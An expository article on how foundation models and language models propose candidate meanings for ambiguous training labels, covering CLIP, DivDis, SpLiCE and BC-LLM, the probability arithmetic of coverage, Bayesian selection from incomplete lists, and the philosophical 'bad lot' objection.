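# Concepts that foundation models represent poorly, and what they leave out when asked to list what a label might mean

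## How pretrained models are used to list what a label might mean

A foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train once on broad data, such as captioned images or text from the web, and that other people then reuse for many tasks. One use is to list what a set of labels might mean. Training labels often fit several concepts equally well, and a classifier trained on them may learn a concept that nobody intended. A pretrained model can list candidate concepts that all fit the labelled data, so that a person or a test can pick out the intended concept, the one the people who made the labels had in mind. This is called hypothesis enumeration, and the model or procedure that produces the list is called the proposer. The list can contain only concepts that the proposer both represents and outputs.

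In an old and probably untrue story, a neural network trained to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest learned to sort them by the weather instead. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated this in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They fine-tuned a version of CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI, to separate pictures of tanks on bright days from pictures of forests on dark days, which it did perfectly. Then they ran the classifier on unlabelled pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated. Among the pictures it ranked as most tank-like, more lacked a tank than contained one. Their own method produced a second classifier that fitted the original labels just as well. To find out how the two differed, they looked for the unlabelled pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most. Two pictures were enough to show that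 the original classifier had learned brightness and the new one picked out tanks.

Leask and colleagues gave no technical details. A reader who asked for some was told that a paper was forthcoming, but Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, still described their company Aligned AI's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) as proprietary. The tank experiment therefore illustrates what hypothesis enumeration is for, but it is poor evidence of how often it works. It is also unclear how much of the success came from CLIP, which presumably represented tanks quite well before fine-tuning.

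In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong uses the term model splintering for cases where the features on which someone built a goal or a concept break down. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to those cases. One of his examples is a set of photographs in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". Someone needs to say whether the label refers to the face or the word only when the two stop matching. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, where several human concepts have a correlation of exactly 1 with one another and with the label on the labelled data, but below 1 on the new data. The labelled data then gives no reason to favour one concept over another. Many concepts may fit. Armstrong mentions a toy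 task with one handwritten digit above another, where people see two features (top digit, bottom digit) although each stroke of each digit would also predict the label. Which features are worth distinguishing depends on which ones stop occurring together in the unlabelled images.

### CLIP, linear probes and concept bottlenecks

Much of the work on listing candidate concepts for images relies on CLIP or on models like it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It is a dual encoder: one network turns an image into a vector, another turns a text into a vector of the same length, and the two meet only when someone compares these vectors, the embeddings. The comparison is by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. In training, a batch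 of $N$ pairs gives $N^2$ possible combinations of image and text, of which $N$ are real. With $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, and $\tau$ for a learned scale, the contrastive loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction grows when an image lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second grows when a caption lies closer to its own image than to the other images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. The loss therefore pushes the encoders to record whatever distinguishes one caption from thousands of others, but does little to make them record things that captions seldom mention.

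SigLIP, a later family of dual encoders, replaces this competition within the batch with a separate yes-or-no classification of every image-text combination. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) gives the SigLIP loss as a sum of terms $-\log\sigma(z_{ij}(\tau\, v_i\cdot t_j+b))$, where $v_i$ and $t_j$ are the embeddings, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $z_{ij}$ is $1$ for a real pair and $-1$ for any other. The design is still current. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) describes contrastive training of dual encoders as the dominant approach to transferable visual representations. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), SigLIP 2 models take the first nine places in a ranking of image encoders for multimodal language models.

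CLIP classifies an image by embedding a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the phrase whose embedding is closest to that of the image. This method needs no labelled examples and, in principle, works for any concept that can be put into a phrase. Radford and colleagues point out that the result is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder.

A linear probe has the same form but gets its weights from labelled examples. A researcher leaves the pretrained model unchanged, collects its embeddings (frozen features), and trains a linear classifier on them. If the probe can predict whether new images contain a cat, the features hold that information in an easily usable form. A probe alone cannot help with ambiguous labels, because one trained on the tank pictures could also use brightness.

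A concept bottleneck model, as described in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), predicts a set of named, human-specified concepts and then uses only those predictions to predict the label. In the notation of *Measuring What Matters* (2026), detectors $g_1,\dots,g_m$ estimate the probability that each concept is present in the input, and a front-end model $h$ maps the concepts to the label. For a skin lesion, the concepts might include streaks and dots, and the label might be melanoma. Someone has to supply the list of concepts before the model can be trained, so much of the research on proposing concepts comes from work on concept bottleneck models.

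### Classifier heads that disagree

One way to list what a label might mean, without using words, is to train several small classifiers, called heads, on a shared feature extractor and push them to fit the labels in different ways. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DivDis. It takes labelled source data, unlabelled target data that includes examples the competing concepts would label differently, and a chosen number of heads $f_1,\dots,f_N$.

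In the Diversify stage, the algorithm repeatedly draws a batch from each dataset and adjusts the network to reduce

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[E(f_i)+\lambda_2 R(f_i)\big]+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j).$$

The cross-entropy term $E$ makes every head predict the source labels correctly. The term $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data,

$$I(f_i,f_j)=\sum_{a,b}p_{ij}(a,b)\,\log\frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)},$$

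where $p_i(a)$ is the share of target images to which head $i$ gives the answer $a$, and $p_{ij}(a,b)$ the share on which head $i$ answers $a$ and head $j$ answers $b$. This is a quantity

that measures how far the joint distribution of the two predictions lies from what independence would give. It falls to zero when one head's answers carry no information about the other's. Lee and colleagues chose independence over plain disagreement for a good reason: a head that outputs the exact opposite of another on every target image disagrees with it everywhere and still relies on the same feature. The remaining term, $R$, keeps each head's mix of answers on the target data close to an expected mix, so that no head can satisfy the loss by giving every target image the same label.

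The Disambiguate stage chooses among the heads. For every target image, the algorithm adds up the differences $|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|$ over all pairs of heads, then asks a person to label the few images with the largest sums. It keeps the head that classifies the most of these images correctly. If all the cows in the labelled data stand on grass and all the camels on sand, labelling a single cow in the desert is enough to tell whether the labels meant the animal or the background.

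This can work very well when there are only a few, clear competing concepts. On a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds always appeared in front of water and landbirds in front of land, DivDis with two heads reached 82.4% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two models. Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar method, ACE, to the video game CoinRun, whose training levels always have a coin at the right-hand end. An agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59% of new levels where the coin was somewhere else, hardly better than an agent that just kept moving right (55.5%). ACE produced two hypotheses about the reward, "reach the right" and "get the coin", and a person selected one by choosing between two pictures. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of the new levels.

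The variants differ mainly in how much disagreement they train for. D-BAT, introduced in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains models to disagree as much as possible on the unlabelled data, in the hope that they spread over the whole space of solutions. For each pattern of disagreement (head one predicts yes and head two no, or the reverse), the published form of ACE finds the unlabelled images that come closest to that pattern and trains the heads towards it on those images alone. The user has to supply a lower bound on how often the concepts disagree. Daniels and colleagues concede that disagreement does not always lead to the intended concept, since heads can fit the labels while disagreeing about something unrelated.

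DivDis as published also changes the feature extractor while it trains the heads. Many people would rather freeze the extractor, which takes less compute and keeps the pretrained features intact. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a recent example from satellite imaging, in which only the heads are trained, to agree on clean images and disagree on blurred ones. With a frozen extractor, every linear head is a linear probe with an extra term in its loss, so the list of hypotheses can include only what a linear classifier can read from those features. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that the choice of pretrained model strongly affects which hypotheses the heads find, even when the features are trainable. The heads also come without names,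 so someone has to look at the images they disagree on and guess what each head responds to.

### A fixed vocabulary

Text matching gives named candidates from the start. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of a large web dataset, after some filtering, and embedded each with CLIP's text encoder. An image's embedding $z$ then becomes a weighted sum of a few of these phrase embeddings. With the phrases as the columns of a matrix $C$, SpLiCE looks for the weights

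$$\min_{w\ge 0}\|w\|_0\quad\text{such that}\quad \cos(z,Cw)\ge 1-\epsilon,$$

that is, for the smallest number of phrases whose sum points almost the same way as the image. (In practice it solves an easier version of this problem.) One correction has to come beforehand. CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two separate cones, a mismatch known as the modality gap, and Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average of each group to bring them together.

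Averaging the weights over the images of each class then shows which phrases set the classes apart, and these phrases can serve as hypotheses. Bhalla and colleagues used this method to find that "woman" went together with "swimwear" in CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset. On the tank pictures, it would presumably return "tank" and a word for the weather. Other tools search a fixed list differently. *Discover and Cure* (2023) clusters the training images and searches a bank of concepts for those whose tie to the label varies between clusters, on the reasoning that a spurious concept is less evenly spread than the shape of an animal.

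However, someone has to choose SpLiCE's vocabulary in advance. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts this fixed dictionary with methods that learn a dictionary from the data. A fixed dictionary is readable but limits what the method can express. Phrases of one or two words are usually too short to describe a relation such as "tank partly hidden behind a tree", and because SpLiCE allows no negative weights, it has no general way to express the absence of something.

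### A language model as proposer

A language model can write candidates of any length and tailor them to the task. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) presents BC-LLM, a system that does this in rounds. First, a language model writes short keyphrases for every example ("diabetes" for a doctor's note, "blue eyes" for a photograph) and uses the most predictive ones to suggest an initial set of concepts, each phrased as a question such as "Does the patient currently have diabetes?". In each round, BC-LLM drops one concept and asks the language model for replacements. The language model answers the new questions for every example, and the system accepts or rejects a replacement based on how well it predicts labels that weren't used to suggest it.

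That last point is the clever part of the design. If the language model saw no data, most of its suggestions would be irrelevant. If it saw all of them, the acceptance rule would let every suggestion through and nothing could overrule a bad one. So BC-LLM shows it a random part $S$ of the data and uses the rest, $S^c$, as a check. In the simplest version it accepts the new concept $\check c$ in place of the old concept $c$ with probability

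$$\alpha=\min\left\{\frac{p(y_{S^c}\mid y_S,\check c,X)}{p(y_{S^c}\mid y_S,c,X)},\,1\right\},$$

where $X$ stands for the inputs, $y$ for the labels, and the other concepts stay as they are. Feng and colleagues often work with about five concepts and five passes over them, which makes some 25 rounds of suggestions. The check can throw out a bad concept, but a good one that the language model never suggests gets no hearing.

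### Four ways the intended concept can go missing

Benoit and colleagues observe that if the desired hypothesis is not among those found, the selection stage cannot make up for it. The same is true of any list. Coverage therefore matters, meaning whether the list contains the intended concept, or how likely it is to. A proposer's blind spots are the concepts it cannot list or almost never lists. They have at least four causes, which affect the three kinds of proposer to different degrees.

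| Why the concept is missing | Heads on frozen features | Fixed vocabulary with text matching | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the features | No head can find it | No phrase can pick it out | May name it, but those features cannot confirm it |
| Entangled with another concept | A head may follow a blend of the two | Phrases for either respond to both | May name both, but scores confuse them |
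| Present, but text matching cannot read it | Not affected | Its phrase scores badly | Affected if text matching scores the candidates |
| Readable, but never proposed | Too few heads, or unhelpful unlabelled data | Its phrase is not in the vocabulary | The model does not suggest it |

If the embeddings of two groups of images do not differ in any usable way, no choice of weights will separate them, whether the weights come from labels, a disagreement term or a phrase. A trainable extractor can learn the missing feature from the labelled images, and a language model may have learned from text that the concept matters. But the concept must still be judged on each image. If the same embedding is used for this, the answers will be close to noise, and a check like the one in BC-LLM will tend to reject a correct suggestion. Feng and colleagues also note that keyphrases may summarise an example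 incompletely, so a detail can be lost before it reaches the proposer.

**Entangled concepts** have a signal in the features, but it is mixed with the signal of something else. In a binding failure, for example, an embedding encodes the colours and objects in a scene but not which colour goes with which object. Disagreement between heads is only a limited help. Daniels and colleagues argue that ACE favours clean concepts because it moves decision boundaries into thinly populated regions of the feature space, on the assumption that the boundaries of human concepts lie there too. That assumption looks doubtful when two concepts share a direction. Entanglement can even remove a concept from SpLiCE's vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues pruned the vocabulary until no two phrases had embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.9. This sensibly removes synonyms, but if CLIP's text encoder gives two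 different concepts nearly the same embedding, it also removes one of them.

Radford and colleagues compared text matching with linear probes on the same CLIP features. Text matching scored 10 to 25 percentage points lower on most datasets and came within 3 points on only five. Part of this gap arises because some class names are ambiguous ("crane" is a bird and a machine), and because a fully trained probe has seen many labelled examples from the dataset it is tested on. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the features often hold more information than text matching can extract. Heads can use this extra information, but a fixed vocabulary or a language model whose suggestions are scored by CLIP cannot.

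How much a phrase can retrieve also depends on the model. In a task that pairs abstract silhouettes with words, *TRACE* (2026) reports 39.5% accuracy for a large SigLIP model and 31.9% for the base version, more than double the score of one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models. A text-matching score alone cannot show whether the weaker model lacks the feature or only the link between the feature and the phrase. A probe trained on unambiguous labels can help distinguish the two, because if it succeeds where the phrase fails, the model did encode the information.

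A concept can be present in a model's representation, distinct from other concepts and easy to read, and still be missing from the list of what a label might mean. When the list comes from training several heads, it can miss concepts because there are too few heads. Lee and colleagues used two in most of their experiments, although DivDis allows more. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) built a test from collages of images with four separate signals, each of which predicts the label, so two heads are too few to give each signal its own. The unlabelled data also matter, because heads that use different concepts will make the same predictions if those concepts always occur together in the data.

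Anyone can check a vocabulary of 15,000 phrases for a missing one by searching it, but a language model has no list of everything it might have suggested. Feng and colleagues give the example of predicting which patients will return to hospital, where "smoking status" alone has endless refinements, such as whether the patient has quit. A list that includes the broad concept looks complete, and that concept may fit the data well enough that nobody looks for the narrower one the labels were about.

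## What a search can guarantee when the right concept may be missing

Suppose that a proposer names the intended concept with probability $q$ each time someone asks it for a candidate, whatever it named before. After $n$ candidates, the chance that the concept has still not come up is $(1-q)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}\approx\frac{3}{q}.$$

The approximation holds for small $q$ because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$. A concept that comes up once in ten candidates takes 29 draws, and one that comes up once in a hundred takes 299. With $q=0.001$ it takes about 3,000, and with $q=0$ no number of draws is enough.

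A fixed vocabulary that lacks the right phrase has $q=0$ exactly. It is harder to tell whether $q$ is zero for a language model, because its output layer gives every possible next word some probability, so no phrase is impossible unless the sampling method discards unlikely words, as many do. The distinction hardly matters in practice, since finding a concept with a one-in-a-billion chance would take three billion draws. Separate requests with the same prompt behave like independent draws, but items in a single list do not, because each item depends on the ones already written. A request for ten more may therefore reach concepts that separate requests would miss, though language models' lists tend to be narrow.

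The same calculation comes up when people sample many answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the number of answers needed grows in proportion to a coefficient that is larger the more rarely the model gives an optimal one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, work with a whole range of tasks at once. For a reference distribution $\pi$ of good answers and a model $\hat\pi$, they define

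$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

the share of good answers that the model gives at least $N$ times more rarely than the reference does. They prove that with a number of samples proportional to $N$, best-of-N falls short of the reference by an amount of the same order as this share. If the reference always names the intended concept, the ratio is $1/q$, and $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ becomes the share of tasks in which $q$ is at most $1/N$. Tasks with $q=0$ never leave that share. If the intended concept lies in a blind spot in one task out of ten, coverage cannot rise above 90%, however long the search runs.

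Chen and colleagues also point out that nobody can estimate this quantity in general, because it depends on an unknown distribution. The same is true of $q$, because someone who doesn't know the intended concept cannot count how often the proposer names it. Best-of-N also needs a reward that identifies the right answer. Ambiguous labels don't provide one, so a person may have to read the 3,000 candidates.

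### Selection from an incomplete list

Labels can still rule out bad candidates, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to do it. Assume that labellers make mistakes 10% of the time, so that each label matches the intended concept with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A candidate concept that agrees with $k$ of 100 labels then has likelihood $0.9^k\,0.1^{100-k}$. Take a list of two candidates, one agreeing with 90 labels and the other with 80, and give them equal prior probabilities. The odds between them are

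$$\frac{0.9^{90}\,0.1^{10}}{0.9^{80}\,0.1^{20}}=\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{10}=9^{10}\approx 3.5\text{ billion to one.}$$

The calculation comes out the same even if neither candidate is the intended concept, because the posterior probabilities have to add up to 1 over the concepts on the list. The better candidate's probability of 0.9999999997 is therefore conditional on one of the two being right.

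*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) starts from the view that all models are false and that updating can only concentrate on the best attainable approximation. It recommends a separate check of whether the winning model fits the data at all. Such a check would help if the list contained only the candidate that agrees with 80 of the 100 labels, because with 10% label noise the right concept would mismatch 20 or more labels only about once in 500 datasets. But the better of the two wrong candidates agrees with about 90 labels, as the right concept should, so it passes the check.

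One possible repair is to add an entry for "something else", but Bayes' rule then requires a probability for the labels under that entry. If the entry means that the labels are coin flips, their likelihood is $0.5^{100}$, and even the candidate with 80 agreements has a likelihood almost three million times higher. If the entry means an unknown concept that fits as well as the intended one should, it roughly ties with the candidate that has 90 agreements, and the result depends on the prior probability assigned to "something else".

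Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its parameter values gives the distribution that produced the data. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews what happens then. Under fairly general conditions, the posterior settles on the available distribution closest to the true one, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a result that goes back to Berk in 1966. More data reduce the influence of the prior, but generally not the effect of misspecification. One remedy in the review raises the likelihood to a power $w$ below 1. In the example above, $w=0.1$ lowers the odds from 3.5 billion to one to 9 to one, which is a more sensible degree of confidence, but the same wrong candidate is still favored.

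When several candidates are about equally wrong, the result can also be arbitrary. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) consider a fair coin and two hypotheses, that heads has probability 0.4 or that it has probability 0.6. After $x$ heads in $n$ tosses, the posterior odds are $(0.4/0.6)^{2x-n}$. Although the data contain no information in favour of either hypothesis, the posterior lies between 1% and 99% in only 27% of datasets of 1,000 tosses, and in under 1% of datasets of a million. In the rest, one hypothesis gets more than 99%, and which one it is depends on chance. If the hypotheses are 0.42 and 0.6, the posterior eventually favours 0.42, which is less wrong, but after 1,000 tosses 0.6 still gets more than 99% in about 15% of datasets.

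Yang and Zhu suggest this is a major reason why Bayesian reconstructions of evolutionary trees so often have probabilities near 100%, even when different analyses of the same data contradict one another. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar overconfidence in macroeconomics and neuroscience. So a posterior concentrated on one candidate concept is no evidence that the list of candidates was complete.

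### How BC-LLM accepts and rejects concepts

BC-LLM, the system in which a language model suggests concepts and held-out data test them, is a serious attempt to get Bayesian guarantees from an unreliable proposer. It models the label with a logistic regression on $K$ concepts,

$$p(Y=1\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\theta_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k\,\phi_{c_k}(x)\Big),$$

where $\phi_{c_k}(x)$ is the answer to question $c_k$ for example $x$. The aim is to sample sets of concepts in proportion to their posterior probability. In a standard Metropolis-Hastings step, the program replaces the current concept $c$ with a proposal $\check c$ with probability

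$$\min\left\{\frac{p(\check c\mid y,X)\,Q(c)}{p(c\mid y,X)\,Q(\check c)},\,1\right\},$$

holding the other concepts fixed. $Q$ is the probability with which the proposer suggests each concept. Dividing by it stops the proposer's favourites from collecting extra probability just because they come up often. But it is very hard to work out how likely a language model was to suggest a particular concept in any of its possible wordings.

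Splitting the data into $S$ and $S^c$ avoids this problem. The posterior probability of a concept is proportional to $p(y_{S^c}\mid y_S,c,X)\cdot p(c\mid y_S,X)$. If the language model, having seen $S$, suggests concepts with exactly the probabilities in the second factor, $Q$ cancels and only the ratio of held-out likelihoods remains. Language models do not meet that condition exactly, so Feng and colleagues wanted a theorem that does not require it.

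In practice, each round starts with a penalised logistic regression that predicts the labels in $S$ from the keyphrases and the remaining concepts. The language model receives the most predictive keyphrases and returns about ten candidate questions, with a probability for each. The program draws one at random, favouring questions whose answers predict the held-out labels well, and applies the acceptance test to it. The first pass over the concepts is greedy to save time. The last 20 concept sets serve as the posterior sample.

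The printed example prompt also contains rules that limit coverage. The language model must not suggest a union of two different concepts, or a question whose answers would match an existing concept's more than 95% of the time. These rules are reasonable for keeping a list tidy, but a language model that followed them would never suggest "stomach pain or fever", even if that was what the label meant.

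In *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, Zhang, Lian and Li (2026) apply the same idea to whole rules written in plain language. They keep ten rules at a time, have a language model revise each, and decide whether to accept each revision by comparing likelihoods on a batch of data. They leave out the prior and $Q$, which they cannot evaluate, and concede that the result only approximates the posterior. The acceptance step still matters a lot. In a task where the hidden rule was whether four numbers have an even sum, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 75.0% when the program accepted every revision. For another task, in which the points form two concentric circles, they followed an earlier protocol and told the language model at the start that the boundary is a circle, so they supplied the right kind of concept by hand.

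### What the convergence theorem assumes

For a set of $K$ concepts $\vec c$, let $L(\vec c)$ be the best expected log-likelihood that a logistic regression on those concepts can reach, and let $C^*$ be the set that maximises it, in any order. Let $\Pi_n$ contain the long-run distributions of BC-LLM on a dataset of size $n$, meaning the distributions that one more pass of the algorithm would leave unchanged. Theorem 3.1 of Feng and colleagues is that, under certain conditions,

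$$\inf_{\pi\in\Pi_n}\pi(C^*)\to 1\quad\text{in probability as } n\to\infty.$$

With enough data, then, the procedure spends almost all its time on the best set.

Feng and colleagues call the members of $C^*$ the true concepts, but they qualify by how well they predict the labels. If brightness predicts the labels on tank pictures better than the presence of a tank does, brightness is the true concept in this sense. The theorem also assumes that one set of concepts predicts the labels better than all others by some margin $\Delta>0$, so it does not apply to fully ambiguous labels, which two concepts fit equally well.

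The condition that concerns the proposer is Assumption G.1(7). Take any $K-1$ concepts $\vec c_{-k}$ that might be in place when the language model has to suggest another. There must be a correct concept $c^*_l$ that is not yet among them, that is the best possible addition, and that satisfies

$$Q(c^*_l;\,\vec c_{-k},y,X)\ge\eta$$

for some fixed $\eta>0$, whatever the data turn out to be, once $n$ is large. In other words, the language model always has at least probability $\eta$ of naming a correct concept that is missing.

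The proof uses $\eta$ to show that the procedure can get out of any wrong set. One pass consists of $K$ rounds. In each, the language model suggests the needed concept with probability at least $\eta$, and with enough data the acceptance test lets it through. So a single pass leads from a wrong set to $C^*$ with probability at least $\eta^K$. A step in the other direction requires the test to accept a worse concept, which happens with probability of at most about $e^{-n\Delta}$. Comparing the two rates gives a bound of the form

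$$1-\pi(C^*)\;\le\;A\,\eta^{-K}\,e^{-n\Delta(1+o(1))},$$

where $A$ depends on how many concept sets the language model could ever produce. (Another assumption keeps that number from growing too fast.)

If $K=5$ and $\eta=0.001$, the factor $\eta^{-K}$ is $10^{15}$, and $e^{-n\Delta}$ cancels it once $n\Delta$ reaches about 35. With $\Delta=0.1$, that takes about 350 examples. A proposer that rarely suggests the right concept therefore requires little extra data, but it does require many rounds. The theorem sets no limit on the number of rounds, because it describes where the procedure settles if it runs indefinitely. Real runs are short. With six concepts, five passes and ten candidates per round, a run produces 300 suggestions. By the formula for independent draws, that is enough to find a concept with $q=0.01$ about 95% of the time, but a concept with $q=0.001$ only about a quarter of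 the time.

With $\eta=0$ the bound is infinite, which reflects a real limit of the procedure. If the language model never suggests a concept, the procedure never visits a set that contains it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes the conditions on the proposal distribution for Metropolis-Hastings in general as "quite minimal". One of them is irreducibility, which means that the procedure can eventually get from any state to any other. This condition fails when the language model cannot suggest some of the concepts. The argument for BC-LLM should still hold if $C^*$ is redefined as the best set among concepts that the language model can suggest, provided that the other assumptions hold for that set. It would then show that selection settles on the best candidate available.

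Feng and colleagues write that BC-LLM converges to the correct concepts even if the language model's prior is inconsistent. That is fair as far as calibration goes. Enough data and rounds will correct for a language model that overrates poor concepts, contradicts itself between rounds and suggests a good concept only once in a thousand tries, but they cannot recover a concept the model never suggests.

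### BC-LLM on clinical notes, birds and hospital patients

Feng and colleagues tested whether BC-LLM finds the right concepts by using labels whose meaning they knew. They generated these labels for real patient notes from a logistic regression on five facts about each patient: alcohol use, smoking, recreational drug use, unemployment and retirement. BC-LLM was not given the label's meaning and searched for six concepts on 100, 200, 400 or 800 notes, with four repetitions at each size. With 400 or more notes, it predicted new labels as well as a model given the five true concepts. It also recovered those concepts better than two other methods that use a language model, and its posterior concentrated on them as the number of notes grew.

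This is good evidence for the selection step but much weaker evidence about coverage, because all five concepts are standard items in a patient's social history, and the notes consisted of the sections on social history and the patient's main complaint. The example keyphrase prompt for clinical notes also lists social determinants of health among the things to look for. A language model would probably name smoking or unemployment within its first few suggestions, so $\eta$ was presumably large. The scoring was also lenient, because a suggested concept counted as correct if its answers had a correlation above 0.5 (in absolute value) with those for a true one. "Currently smokes" can therefore count as a match for "has ever smoked", although the distinction is essential for some purposes.

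In two other experiments, nobody knew the full set of right concepts. On seven tasks of telling related birds apart, again with the meaning of the labels hidden, BC-LLM predicted better than both of the other language-model methods and gradually gave less weight to backgrounds and to how the bird was sitting. At a San Francisco hospital, BC-LLM added four concepts from doctors' notes to an existing model that predicted which heart failure patients would return within 30 days. The model's AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.60 to 0.64. Clinicians on the hospital's data science team, one of them a co-author, said they had not thought of building many of these features. So a language model's list can include concepts that people missed, but the experiment had no way of finding concepts that both missed.

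### Bad lots and unconceived alternatives

Many philosophers of science hold that scientists reason by inference to the best explanation, accepting whichever available hypothesis explains the evidence best. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen objected that this hypothesis may be "the best of a bad lot", because scientists can only compare the hypotheses they have thought of. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997) adds that even if the best of all possible explanations were usually true, the rule would need an extra premise, which for van Fraassen is that the truth is more likely than not to be among the available hypotheses.

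In terms of candidate concepts, this is simple arithmetic:

$$\Pr(\text{winner is right})=\Pr(\text{right one is listed})\times\Pr(\text{it wins}\mid\text{it is listed}).$$

The probability that a search selects the right concept is the probability that its list of candidates contains that concept (coverage), multiplied by the probability that the search selects it when it is listed. A perfect selection rule can only raise the second factor to 1, so confidence that the selected concept is right should never exceed confidence that the list contains the right concept.

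Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) adds a historical reason for doubting the list. According to a review by Votsis, the book argues that scientists throughout history failed to conceive of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theories they held. Scientists later accepted some of those alternatives, and Stanford infers that today's scientists are in the same position. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) separates alternatives that scientists could have thought of at the time from those they could not. This distinction also applies to proposers, because more draws will eventually find a concept with a small $q$ but not one with $q=0$.

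*Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* divides replies to van Fraassen into those that change the rule of inference so that the objection no longer applies and those that attack the objection itself. One such change is to require that the best explanation also be good enough in absolute terms. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, goes further and argues that justification never depended on comparing rivals. For candidate concepts, an absolute standard is useful because it would reject a lone candidate that agrees with only 80 labels out of 100. But it would not reject a wrong concept that fits as well as the right one should, and such concepts are the reason for enumerating hypotheses.

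Another change is to conclude only that the winner is approximately true. This transfers badly, because brightness was an excellent approximation to "tank" on the labelled pictures but a poor one on the unlabelled pictures where it mattered.

*There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (Davey, 2024) proposes that people may infer to the best explanation only once they have certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations, which tends to happen late in an inquiry. For hypothesis enumeration, this means learning something about the list before choosing from it, which seems sound. But a concept in a blind spot is not easily available to the proposer, even if it is obvious to the people who made the labels, so the necessary beliefs cannot come from the proposer's own output.

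*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) discusses the reply to Stanford that a scientific community may conceive of what its individual members miss. A search can do the equivalent by pooling several proposers. If two proposers each miss the intended concept in 10% of tasks, both miss it in 1% of tasks when their misses are independent, but in 10% when they miss it in the same tasks. Dual encoders trained on web captions with similar losses are likely to share many gaps, so adding a second one may help less than adding a person or a model trained on different data.

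Mizrahi argues that those who accept Stanford's reasoning should also stop believing their own antirealism (the view that such theories do not deserve belief as true). This argument has no bearing on a proposer whose gaps researchers can measure directly. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* makes a more useful point, that the main task for scientific realists is to give evidence that plausible unconceived alternatives are unlikely. Historians cannot repeat the past to collect that evidence, but researchers can give a proposer a few hundred tasks whose intended concept is already known and count how often that concept appears on its list. Because the gaps are systematic, the count holds only for concepts of the kind tested, and a perfect record on animals and backgrounds would be poor evidence about negation.

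## Proofs about what a single embedding can express

A classifier head receives an image only as a list of features, so it must give the same answer to any two images whose features are identical. If the intended concept applies to one of them and not to the other, the head gets one wrong. Suppose that 20% of inputs fall into such pairs, and that both members of a pair are equally likely to come up. Every head then errs on at least half of that 20%, which is 10% of all inputs. More generally, write $\phi(x)$ for the features of input $x$, and $\rho(z)$ for the share of inputs with features $z$ to which the concept applies. No head can have an error rate below

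$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\rho(\phi(x)),\,1-\rho(\phi(x))\}\big].$$

This error floor is the same for a linear head and a deep network, and more labels do not lower it. It can also distort the choice between candidate concepts. Suppose no head can match the intended concept on more than 90% of inputs, but the features fully capture a rival concept that agrees with 93% of the labels. The rival will then look better than the intended concept.

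Different scenes can end up with the same features if an encoder simply adds up their parts. Take four vectors of three numbers each:

$$\text{red}=(1,1,1),\quad \text{blue}=(-1,1,1),\quad \text{cube}=(1,-1,1),\quad \text{sphere}=(-1,1,-1).$$

The sum for "red cube and blue sphere" is $(0,2,2)$. The sum for "blue cube and red sphere" has the same four terms, so it is also $(0,2,2)$. If the two scenes are equally common, a head that predicts from this sum whether the cube is red will be wrong half the time.

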